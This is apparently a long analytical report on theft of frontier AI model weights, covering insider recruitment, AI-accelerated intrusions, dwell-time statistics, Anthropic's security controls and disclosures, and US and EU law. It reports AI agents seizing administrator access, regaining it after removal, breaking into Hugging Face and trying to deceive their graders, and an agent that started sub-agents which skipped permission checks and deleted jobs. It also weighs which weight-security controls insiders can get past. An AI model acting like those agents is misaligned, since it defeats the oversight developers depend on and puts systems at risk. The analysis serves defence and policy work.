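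Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells AI-based security to companies and the US government, so an alarming result is good advertising for it. Anthropic has the opposite interest. At the Post's request, Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Cognition, another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's findings. He judged that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. His opinion is the closest to an independent one, although he did not repeat the test.

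The value of Anthropic's partial detection is hard to judge without knowing its timing. An alarm in the second hour could have let someone stop most of the reading, but one in the eleventh would only have helped establish what had happened. At the worked example's detection rate of 0.5% a day, the chance of noticing a 12-hour intrusion would be about one in 400, so a defender who relies on catching intruders eventually would almost always be too late.

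These tests are also weaker evidence of how often break-ins succeed than their publicity suggests, because a security startup has little reason to announce a failed attempt. The two successes show that entry was possible in those weeks and by those routes. Both companies say they have since closed off the access.

### What AI does to the speed of an intrusion

Hacktron's researchers first tried Claude Opus 4.8, which struggled over several sessions to produce a working attack. They succeeded once Opus 5 came out. Because the people and the target were the same, this is about as close to a controlled comparison of the two models as a real break-in is likely to give. The researchers had a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for qualified security professionals, so an ordinary customer could not simply have repeated the attack, but a state with its own capable model would not face that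 restriction.

Hacktron concluded that work that once took a well-resourced team months can now take days. The company sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its own result supports the claim for at least one target.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the same ability on a simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. The result measures skill better than stealth, because no defenders were watching the network and the test did not penalize noisy attacks. Developers have since released stronger models, and the best of them would probably succeed more often.

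The worked example can show how faster intrusions would affect a combined campaign. Suppose AI cuts preparation time by a factor of ten, for thieves with and without an insider. This factor is invented, like the other inputs. The transfer takes as long as before, because AI does not speed up a capped connection, and the chance of discovery remains 0.5% a day.

| Egress limit | Insider | Preparation (days) | Transfer (days) | Chance of staying unnoticed | Chance before the speed-up |
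|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | No | 19.5 | 18.5 | 83% | 34% |
| 10 Mbit/s | Yes | 4.5 | 18.5 | 89% | 73% |
| 1 Mbit/s | No | 19.5 | 185 | 36% | 15% |
| 1 Mbit/s | Yes | 4.5 | 185 | 39% | 32% |

Everyone does better when a model writes better attacks, but the outside team gains far more. An insider used to save the thieves 150 days and double their chance of staying unnoticed. Now the insider saves 15 days and raises the chance by less than a tenth. Recruitment does not become ten times faster, so thieves who spent a month recruiting an insider would lose more time than the insider saved them.

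Faster remote attacks don't help against a network as isolated as the one at Natanz. If AI keeps speeding up intrusions, the insiders worth recruiting will increasingly be those with physical access to such networks.

The calculation also assumes that a fast attack is no easier to notice on any given day than a slow one. If AI agents do ten days' work in one and are ten times as likely to be caught on that day, the thieves save time but are just as likely to be discovered. Under the tighter cap, the transfer now takes up at least 90% of the campaign's length, so defenders have by far the most time to notice something during that stage.

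### AI agents that start inside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, to look for answers to the security tasks OpenAI had set them. The agents had also gained a good deal of access within OpenAI.

From 26 June they had administrator control of an internal service that supplied software to research systems. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July and took the service offline, but agents later regained similar access. On 19 July they took control of an underlying machine and moved through the systems connected to it. They became administrators of a group of cloud machines that OpenAI rents, and obtained credentials for services that store secrets, manage identities and build software. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

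OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and no public account describes agents copying weights. But a weight thief would want much the same access. Identity management systems control who can access what, and systems that store secrets may hold keys, so the agents had obtained credentials relevant to the second and third staging steps. Whether those credentials could have given access to any weights is not public.

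During its response, OpenAI moved the weights of the model family involved to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys. These steps were meant to contain a model, but they would also help stop a thief. They also show that readable or potentially readable copies of a recent internal model were in ordinary research locations until that summer, the kind of place RAND warned about.

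The agents had the advantages of both an insider and an outside hacking team. They had authorised access to a small part of OpenAI's systems, as a junior contractor might, and the skill to find flaws and move from one system to the next. A human thief usually has only one of these advantages and needs a partner for the other. However, nobody outside OpenAI directed the agents, and they weren't after weights. The incident shows what access such agents can gain, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them for theft.

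OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by how much people can attend to and coordinate. The worked example relies on the second assumption, because it adds up the lengths of consecutive steps. If many agents search for the weights, try to reach them and look for keys all at once, and share what they find, the preparation time falls towards the length of the longest step. In the original figures for an outside team, that would be 90 days instead of 195.

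The more worrying possibility for defenders is that an outside operation gains influence over AI agents already working inside a developer. It would then have inside help without approaching an employee who could report it, so the worked example's break-even point for reported approaches would no longer apply. No public case of this exists.

Agents have weaknesses as accomplices. These agents overloaded the internal service until it failed on 4 July, and OpenAI found the takeover the next day, nine days after it began. If the chance of discovery were a constant 0.5% a day, discovery would take 200 days on average. The models also wrote down their reasoning at length, including their attempts to deceive the software that graded them. Investigators can read such records afterwards, and in principle a monitor can read them as they appear, but nobody can read a disloyal employee's thoughts. Training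 agents for stealth might remove some of these weaknesses, and OpenAI expects attackers to refine such groups of agents and use them deliberately.

### Business systems and weight stores

AI companies have now had both insider theft and outside hacking, but in separate incidents. Ding copied Google's documents for eleven months while working there. Outsiders gained access to OpenAI's discussions in 2023 and its code in 2026. A combined campaign also requires the insider and the hackers to find each other, and the plot against Tesla failed at that step.

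It also matters what the intruders reached. Infobae argues that every AI laboratory is really two companies. One builds the model and guards it closely, and the other pays salaries, sells licences and holds meetings with the same software as other businesses. Outsiders keep getting into the second. The distinction is useful because a report that someone has "hacked Anthropic" could refer to either one.

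The same article says that the recent incidents did not get past the protections around model weights. But as far as the public knows, nobody involved tried to take any weights, so the incidents don't show how strong those protections are. Hacktron says it stopped once it had proved that it could reach the code, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and the recorder in OpenAI's conference room could capture only speech.

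The three leaks of weights are also inconclusive. NovelAI's models were small, and an intruder in its code repositories could reach them, while Meta and Mistral had given copies of their models to other people. A developer that keeps its best model in a few well-guarded places avoids those weaknesses, but it could still lose the weights in some other way.

Stolen business data can also help attackers reach model weights. Meeting transcripts and staff messages can reveal who works on which system and perhaps where the weights are, information an insider would otherwise supply. Personnel records would be useful to anyone looking for an insider. An intrusion into the second company could therefore be the opening stage of a combined campaign against the first, even if the intruders never come near a weights file.

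Nobody has published a test at a frontier developer of the steps between the two, from reaching the weights to moving them out. A developer could run one by giving testers a cooperating employee and a dummy file as large as a real model, then measuring how long it takes someone to stop them and how far they get first.

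## How often insiders turn and how long intrusions go unnoticed

A test with a cooperating employee would show how well a developer can stop a combined campaign, but not how easily thieves could find such an employee. Estimating that requires the share of staff who are disloyal. A threat model also needs a realistic daily chance of discovery to replace the invented 0.5%. AI developers don't publish either number, so analysts use figures from breach investigations, court cases and studies of spies, though some of the most quoted percentages have very little to do with disloyal employees.

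### What a share of breaches measures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that insiders were involved in 12% of 22,345 breaches. The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*. The previous edition of Verizon's report, as quoted by the security association ASIS, defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data.

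Most of these insiders were careless rather than disloyal. Verizon attributes 1,750 breaches to errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and 766 (3.4%) to staff who misused their access. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, as when an employee emailed company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% and espionage in 4%.

Stolen passwords can distort the insider count even more than mistakes do. Verizon treats an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password as an outsider, but a study that attributed the breach to the account's owner would reach a very different total. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches that involved neither error nor misuse. The table shows how much the insider share of the same breaches changes with the definition. Its first and last rows are rough calculations from Verizon's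 percentages.

| Who counts as an insider | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Staff who misuse their access for money or espionage | About 1% |
| All staff who misuse their access | 3.4% |
| All staff, including those who make mistakes | 12% |
| All staff, plus intruders who abuse credentials | Almost half |

The share also depends on what else is in the sample. It fell from 18% in the 2025 edition to 12% in 2026, even though the number of breaches involving insiders rose from roughly 2,200 to 2,700. Verizon had nearly doubled the total number of breaches it analysed, partly by collecting data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns.

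Verizon's insider category is too narrow for an AI developer because it includes contractors and interns but puts suppliers and hosting companies in a separate group, "partners". A cloud provider's technician who stole weights from a rented machine would not count as an insider.

Surveys of companies give even higher numbers. In a survey of 434 respondents presented by Carnegie Mellon University (2006), insiders were behind 32% of incidents, up from 20% a year earlier, and 55% of respondents had experienced an insider incident. The data are twenty years old, but people still confuse the share of incidents caused by insiders with the share of respondents who had experienced one.

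None of these figures is a rate per employee. A company where insiders cause 12% of breaches could have one disloyal person in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Verizon does report one per-employee figure. NetClean, whose software runs on almost 270,000 work computers, found that about 1 in 500 employees had used a work device to open material that could expose them to blackmail. This measures vulnerability, and most of those employees will presumably never be blackmailed.

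### Insiders who had outside partners

The best count of insiders with outside partners comes from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Its *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 malicious insiders in US cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property, mostly from federal criminal courts. Of these, 238 (21.3%) colluded with at least one outsider, and 67 of the 238 also had a partner inside the organisation. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders (14% of the total).

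The one-fifth figure covers insider cases involving any outsider, who may be a relative cashing the cheques from a fraud or a competitor buying stolen files. The institute doesn't break collusion down by type of crime or count how many of the outsiders hacked anything, so the share of cases that were combined campaigns can't be worked out from its data.

Verizon found more than one kind of actor in only about 1% of misuse breaches, roughly eight cases. Part of the twentyfold gap probably comes from the employees who emailed work home, since they needed no accomplice and would rarely end up in federal court. Criminal investigators are also better placed than a company to find out who received stolen files. And Verizon might count a break-in with inside help as a system intrusion, a much larger category, instead of as misuse.

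Neither source gives the figure that matters most for weight theft, the share of outside operations that have an insider. Even if a fifth of disloyal insiders worked with a hacker, the share of hackers working with an insider could be tiny, because hackers far outnumber disloyal insiders.

The court cases also give a little evidence about who these insiders are. In an earlier count, CERT found that contractors and temporary staff had committed 34 of more than 300 insider crimes, and employees of outsourcing companies another 11, although executives in a survey had named contractors and temporary staff as a leading concern. This does not show that contractors are safer, because they may also be a small share of the workforce. If they made up only 5% of it, they would be about twice as likely as permanent staff to commit such a crime.

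### Spies whom the authorities identified

Convicted spies are a closer match than fraudsters for the people a state might use against an AI developer. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), written for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, used press accounts, books and other open sources to study 209 Americans who spied or tried to spy in that period. Most passed or tried to pass defence secrets to a foreign government, but some were leakers or people who broke export laws. Not all were convicted, because Herbig also included people who defected, died or accepted a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence against them.

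Of the 209 people, 67 began spying in 1990 or later, and 59% of those volunteered while 41% were recruited. In the worked example, thieves had to spend time finding an employee and risk being reported to the police. A volunteer spares them both. Volunteers take on some of that risk themselves, because many first contact a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to be interested. Authorities stopped 28% of the whole group before they had passed anything on.

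Herbig doesn't estimate how many Americans had the opportunity to spy, so her total doesn't give a rate. A made-up figure of one million people with access to valuable secrets at any given time after 1990 gives a sense of scale. Sixty-seven new spies in 26 years is about 2.6 a year. If each was active for three years, about eight would be active at once, or 0.0008% of the million. For the true share to be 0.5%, there would have to be about 650 spies for every known one.

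Herbig is sure that more spies exist than are publicly known, but 650 times as many is hard to believe. On the other hand, most people with a security clearance handle little that a foreign service would work hard to get. A frontier AI developer has some of the world's most valuable secrets and a fairly small staff. If a state focuses on a few such companies, the rate of spying there could be many times the national average.

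### How long intruders and spies last

Dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, is better documented than how often insiders turn. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days. According to Fixed Intel, a security news site, it was 11 days in 2024 and 146 in 2015. Mandiant attributes the recent rise to some attackers staying hidden for longer.

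Kutscher reports that espionage intrusions go unnoticed for a median of 122 days. A weight thief would probably belong to this group, whereas the overall median includes many criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom.

If the chance of discovery is the same every day, as in the worked example, the daily chance is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the median time to discovery. The headline median of 14 days gives a daily chance of almost 5%. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage gives 0.57%, which is close to the example's invented rate of 0.5%. At 0.57%, thieves with an insider and the looser egress limit would have a 70% chance of staying unnoticed, compared with 73% in the original example. At the 5% rate they would have only a 4% chance, so a developer that used the headline median would be far too confident of noticing the theft.

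The best attackers probably go unnoticed for even longer than 122 days. Investigators can measure dwell time only for discovered intrusions, which leaves out the most successful ones. They also need records of when the intrusion began. Kutscher writes that one kind of espionage malware has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90. An investigator without the early logs might date the start of an intrusion too late.

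Dwell time runs from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, so it doesn't show how long the defender has to prevent a theft. An intruder discovered after 122 days may have copied everything in the first week.

Organisations are getting better at finding intruders themselves. In 2025 they were the first to detect the malicious activity in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party alerted them in another 34%, and the attackers presumably did so in the remaining 14%. The median intrusion went unnoticed for nine days when the organisation found it and 25 days when someone else reported it. Someone stealing model weights quietly would not send a ransom note, so the developer would have to rely on its own monitoring or on a government or another company noticing something.

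Kutscher also gives a median of 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They are the closest match in Mandiant's data to a combined campaign, because they have authorised access and state backing. But most of them mainly want the salary, and a competent worker who steals nothing is easy to overlook. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a company would notice a placed employee who started copying weights.

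Human spies last much longer than either group. Of Herbig's 67 recent offenders, 21% passed information for less than a year, about a third for one to five years, and 18% for more than five years. Roughly seven in ten of those who passed anything continued for at least a year. If the risk of discovery is constant, that implies a daily chance of about 0.1%. This estimate applies best to an insider who passes on knowledge or documents while a campaign is being prepared, since nobody in the study had to move terabytes of data.

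Long spying careers seem to be getting rarer. Among spies who began before 1980, 37% lasted five years or more, twice the share in the latest group. Part of this trend, which Herbig calls heartening, may come from the way the data were collected. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and a spy who began in 1995 and was still active in 2015 would not be in the study.

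### The Manhattan Project rate in AI 2027

In his forecast for AI 2027, Dean assumed that about 0.5% of privileged staff at the leading American developer were compromised in 2024, or 5 people out of 1,000. The number rises to 20 out of 2,000 (1%) at the end of 2026, then falls to one spy among 200 people in August 2027, after the company has cut most of its staff off from its secrets. Dean calls the starting rate roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, but he gives no count of those spies and cites no source.

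The comparison is plausible on a generous count. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. If all four were among the project's thousand most important people, the rate is 0.4%. But Greenglass was a machinist and Seborer a technician, and it is doubtful that either belonged to that group. Counting only Fuchs and Hall, the rate is 0.2%.

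Counting the whole project changes the rate far more. Other people spied at other sites, but the project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, so even a dozen spies would be only about 0.01%. The 0.4% figure is about 40 times higher, mostly because of the choice of who counts as important. The number of spies is also uncertain. Seborer's name became public only in 2019, more than 70 years after the war, and other spies may still be unidentified.

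Dean's "privileged" staff are also the wrong group for estimating weight theft. He defines them as people with authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of secret information from the past month. A well-informed researcher who fits that definition may have no access to the weights, and an administrator with full access to the weights might know few of the research secrets. Dean counts staff as compromised only if they actively leak to the rival country, whether as spies or under coercion, so his rate leaves out people who would help a criminal group.

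### The chance of at least one compromised employee

If each of n people has the same chance p of being compromised, and one person's chance doesn't depend on another's, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to Dean's two rates and to the two lower readings of the Manhattan Project.

| People with access | p = 0.01% | p = 0.2% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
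|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 86% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 2% | 33% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |

At Dean's starting rate, a company that gives 1,000 people access should assume that at least one is working for somebody else. The chance of having at least one such insider falls to 39% if the company cuts access to 100 people, and to about 10% if it cuts access to 20, as some of RAND's experts wanted. At the lowest rate, the company would probably have no spy even among 1,000 people with access. The uncertainty about the rate therefore matters as much as the number of people with access.

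Respondents in Dean's smaller poll put the chance that at least one of 200 researchers is compromised at 51%, which under the formula implies a rate of 0.36% per person. That is close to Dean's 0.5%, but both figures are informed guesses, and the poll covered spies from any foreign country, while Dean counts only people who leak to one rival.

The assumption that insiders turn independently of one another is doubtful. Herbig found that friends or relatives had brought in 41% of the recruited spies who began after 1990. Greenglass came to Soviet intelligence through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Intelligence services also choose which organisations to target, and a service that has placed one person in a company may find it easier to place a second.

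This kind of clustering makes it less likely that a company has any spies, but more likely that it has several. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody has targeted a company, so p is zero, and an even chance that a state has targeted it heavily, so p is 1%. The average is still 0.5%. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one spy falls from 99% to 50%, and with 100 people it falls from 39% to 32%. But the chance of two or more spies among the 100 rises from 9% to 13%. For a developer that relies on a second person's approval, the chance of two or more spies matters more than the chance of at least one.

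A compromised person may also be no use to the thieves. Suppose that one in ten of 1,000 privileged employees can reach a readable copy of the weights, and that these 100 people are as likely to be compromised as anybody else. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is 39%, compared with 99% for all 1,000 employees. People with deeper access might be less likely to turn because the company vets them more carefully, or more likely because they are better targets. Someone who passes on research gossip might refuse to join a theft that could end in prison.

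Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In October he told a podcast he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence for the claim, such as a name, an incident or an investigation. Coxon knows how the two companies vet their staff and considers the vetting far too lax, but the article doesn't mention any experience in counterintelligence.

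Coxon could be this confident without assuming an unusual rate of disloyalty. If the companies had 5,000 employees between them, a rate of only 0.046%, about a tenth of Dean's, would give a 90% chance of at least one spy. So Coxon may well be right even if he has seen only what the public has. He also warned that such access would let China steal models at any time. That is a much stronger claim, because a spy may work on a team that can't access the models.

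## What developers and outside reviewers report about protection

Anthropic's public commitments on weight theft depend on what an insider can access. The company promises to stop weight theft by employees who have no access to the systems that process weights, but it makes no such promise about employees who do have access or anyone working for a foreign state.

### Which attackers Anthropic says it can stop

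In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the protections cover hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, "basic" insiders, and state-sponsored attacks that don't single out Anthropic. They do not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, "sophisticated" insiders, or any insider compromised by a state.

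The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" describe an insider's permissions, not their skill. A basic insider has no lasting or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. An engineer who can request access therefore counts as sophisticated even if they have little technical skill.

The promise covers very few of the combined campaigns that should worry a developer most. It covers both a criminal gang and the salesperson the gang recruits, at least separately. If the gang recruits the engineer instead, the promise excludes the engineer, who is the more useful partner. It excludes the whole campaign if a state recruits either employee.

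Attackers who are out of scope still face defences. Anyone at Anthropic who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls apply to the people Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against them, but that doesn't mean they could easily succeed.

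### The dispute over Anthropic's own policy

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). On that day, eight days before Opus 4 came out, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It called the change a minor revision.

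Critics inferred that Anthropic had changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one in time. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The critics also argued that the exception is broader than it seems, because an outside hacker who takes over an engineer's account gets the engineer's permissions. A company that can't stop its engineers might therefore also be unable to stop a criminal gang, which it promises to do.

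This argument is partly right. Several of Anthropic's controls tie a login to a physical key, an approved device and an approved network, so a hijacked account is less useful to thieves than a willing engineer. But the controls that stop a willing engineer are also the last defence against a hacker who gets past the login checks, so a weakness in them could help either one.

Another dispute concerned the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. One critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. In the critic's reading, "insiders" meant Anthropic's own employees, so staff at Amazon or Google counted as outside attackers, whom the company had promised to stop. One reply from Anthropic's side was that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. In another, the writer accepted that partners' employees were in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no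 authorised access to weights. The writer's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but he or she admitted not knowing all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

These replies conflict on whether the promise covers the technicians. Anthropic requires partners who host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. Outsiders would need an audit of the cloud providers themselves to judge whether they comply.

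Anthropic's reasons for excluding the strongest attackers have also changed. In 2025 it justified excluding targeted state attacks by predicting that tests would show the model added little to a state's ability to do harm. That reason gets weaker as models improve and thieves have more to gain from the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, instead acknowledges a limit in the company's defences, stating that stopping states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

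### The ten disclosed controls

The February report names ten notable controls on weights. The last column of this table is a judgement based on Anthropic's short descriptions, not a claim by the company.

| Control | Stated purpose | Effect on an insider who already has access |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down large transfers and make them easier to detect | Strong |
| Two-party approval | Require a second employee to approve access to weights | Strong |
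| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Strong |
| Central monitoring | Spot suspicious patterns across systems | Strong, if someone acts on the alarm |
| Software allowlisting | Let only approved programs run on staff devices | Some |
| Device authorisation | Let only company-managed devices log in to systems with weights | Some |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Some |
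| Network segmentation | Stop an intruder moving from less sensitive systems to more sensitive ones | Little |
| Hardware security keys | Prevent password theft through fake login pages | Little |
| Hourly re-authentication | Limit how long stolen credentials work | Little |

Only four of the ten seem likely to do much to hinder an insider with access. Three of those four act mainly when someone tries to copy the weights or move them out, the stages where an insider saves the thieves the least time.

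None of the ten controls is about choosing or supporting staff. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 that included several clearance levels, a formal insider-threat programme, attack exercises with simulated insiders, fake model weights as bait, and searches of its premises for surveillance devices. The company may well have done all of this, since the ten are only a selection and it had added more than 100 controls by May 2025.

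The list also leaves out the numbers an outsider would need to judge how well the controls work. The results of the worked example depend heavily on the egress limit and the daily chance of discovery, and Anthropic has published neither. In May 2025 it called the limits "preliminary" and said it expected rates would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the exact egress limit secret, because publishing it would help thieves plan.

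### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the report's appendix on weight security. The scope is much the same as before. ASL-3 protects against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, while sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack remain out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers.

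Anthropic's claim is more reliable about itself than about its rivals, whose defences it can't inspect. The claim fits RAND's view in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the highest level of protection. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because a company looks less negligent if all its competitors have the same weakness.

The August report lists the same ten controls, but according to the commentary, Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. In the February report, it marked a redaction on only one control, two-party approval. The increase could mean the company found more weaknesses, wrote about them more frankly, or became more careful about what it publishes.

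Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting weights will get harder:

- It is adding computing power from several providers whose security is not equally mature.
- Models, and with them the attackers who use them, are improving faster than defences.
- Theft becomes more attractive as the company closes off easier ways to exploit its models, for example by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

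Progress against distillation could increase the demand for insiders, because a rival that can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more reason to pay someone for the weights.

### Controls that were not working

A company can describe a control in good faith and be wrong about whether it is running. In its February report, Anthropic listed real-time filters against biological weapons among the ASL-3 protections. In its August report, it disclosed that these filters had not been running on traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback for training. The setting that turned them off also stopped the logging of what they would have caught. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

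This failure didn't involve weights, and a later review of the retained transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. But it lasted eleven months, and the February report came out during that time. If an egress limit failed in the same way, the company could report in good faith that the limit was in place when it wasn't.

The August report also describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee's AI use was not logged. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the damage, an obvious sign that someone quietly copying files would not have left. It thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

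Anthropic says that new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping checks, but that its monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover all employees or everything that happens on sensitive clusters. The security team separately monitors servers and staff devices for outside hackers and disloyal employees, so a human thief might have set off an alarm that the agents did not. But as staff hand more of their work to agents, a gap in either kind of monitoring also weakens the other.

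Early in 2026, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its models and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. This is much better evidence than a list of controls, because someone tried to make the monitoring fail. However, the test covered the monitoring of AI agents and doesn't show how long a human thief would go unnoticed.

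Nobody has reviewed the whole August report at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic and has been able to order such a review since April. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the Trust should at least order one next time. The August report does include a review by one of Anthropic's own Claude models, but that is hardly independent.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming things that it could have kept to itself, but he doubts that it would notice a serious problem as reliably as it claims. For example, he cites security evaluations in which models gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a misconfigured third-party environment that let the models reach the internet. According to Mowshowitz, the company discovered them only when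 events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests.

Self-reports like these are good evidence of what a company intends to protect against, and very good evidence of a weakness when the company admits one. They are much weaker evidence that a control works. Even precise figures often measure effort rather than results. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside its target of 5–10%, but this figure doesn't measure how well those employees would catch thieves.

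### What developers recommend for the industry

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for all frontier developers. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July says the company can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

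The recommendations become stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should take precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, its developer would probably need security close to RAND's SL4.

The strictest recommendations apply once AI can fully automate the work of large research teams or dramatically speed it up. A developer should then be able to argue that its models would give little help to malicious insiders trying to cause a catastrophe, even those with the highest level of access. Anthropic says this would probably mean restricting or monitoring everyone, including the chief executive. By contrast, the threats covered by its own 2025 standard excluded any employee who could even request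 access to the weights.

Anthropic again suggests SL4 for this stage, although it wants protection against attackers backed by the most capable states. SL4 isn't meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would surely be one. The SL5 Task Force, which plans for the same situation, aims for SL5. Anthropic says that security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement, so SL4 might be enough if the most capable states had joined one, but it would probably be too low if a leading state had not.

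Anthropic's own plan for this stage is less demanding. The company promises to carry out ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI systems to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It had launched the research projects by April 2026. The detailed targets are in a separate roadmap, and GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, points out that the company does not treat them as hard commitments.

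METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It finds that each developer commits to protecting its model weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models' capabilities become more dangerous.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracked, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set security requirements for models with "High" capability but left the standard for the next level, "Critical", to be written later. These documents describe the protection a developer should have when a model reaches a threshold, but not which attackers the developer can stop today.

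### How outsiders rate the companies

The AI security newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies as broadly at SL3, meaning they can disrupt attacks by criminal groups and insiders but not by states.

This rating is roughly consistent with Dean's forecast that the leading developer would reach the third level by the end of 2026. But Dean defines the levels more precisely than RAND does, so two people could agree on every fact about a company and still rate it differently.

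A rating of SL3 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statements. SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, but Anthropic says it has not yet invested enough to stop those with access to the weights. A company could defend well against criminal hackers and still miss SL3 because it is weak against insiders. An insider and outside hackers working together would go through a developer's weakest point, which a single overall rating may hide.

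### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, and those attackers must include insiders, but the requirement does not settle how much access to assume an insider has.

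California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, which gives companies a legal reason to report accurately.

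SB 53 is less useful for learning about thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer that knew a government had copied its model and was quietly using it for research would not have to report the theft under this rule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

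## Which controls lengthen a combined campaign

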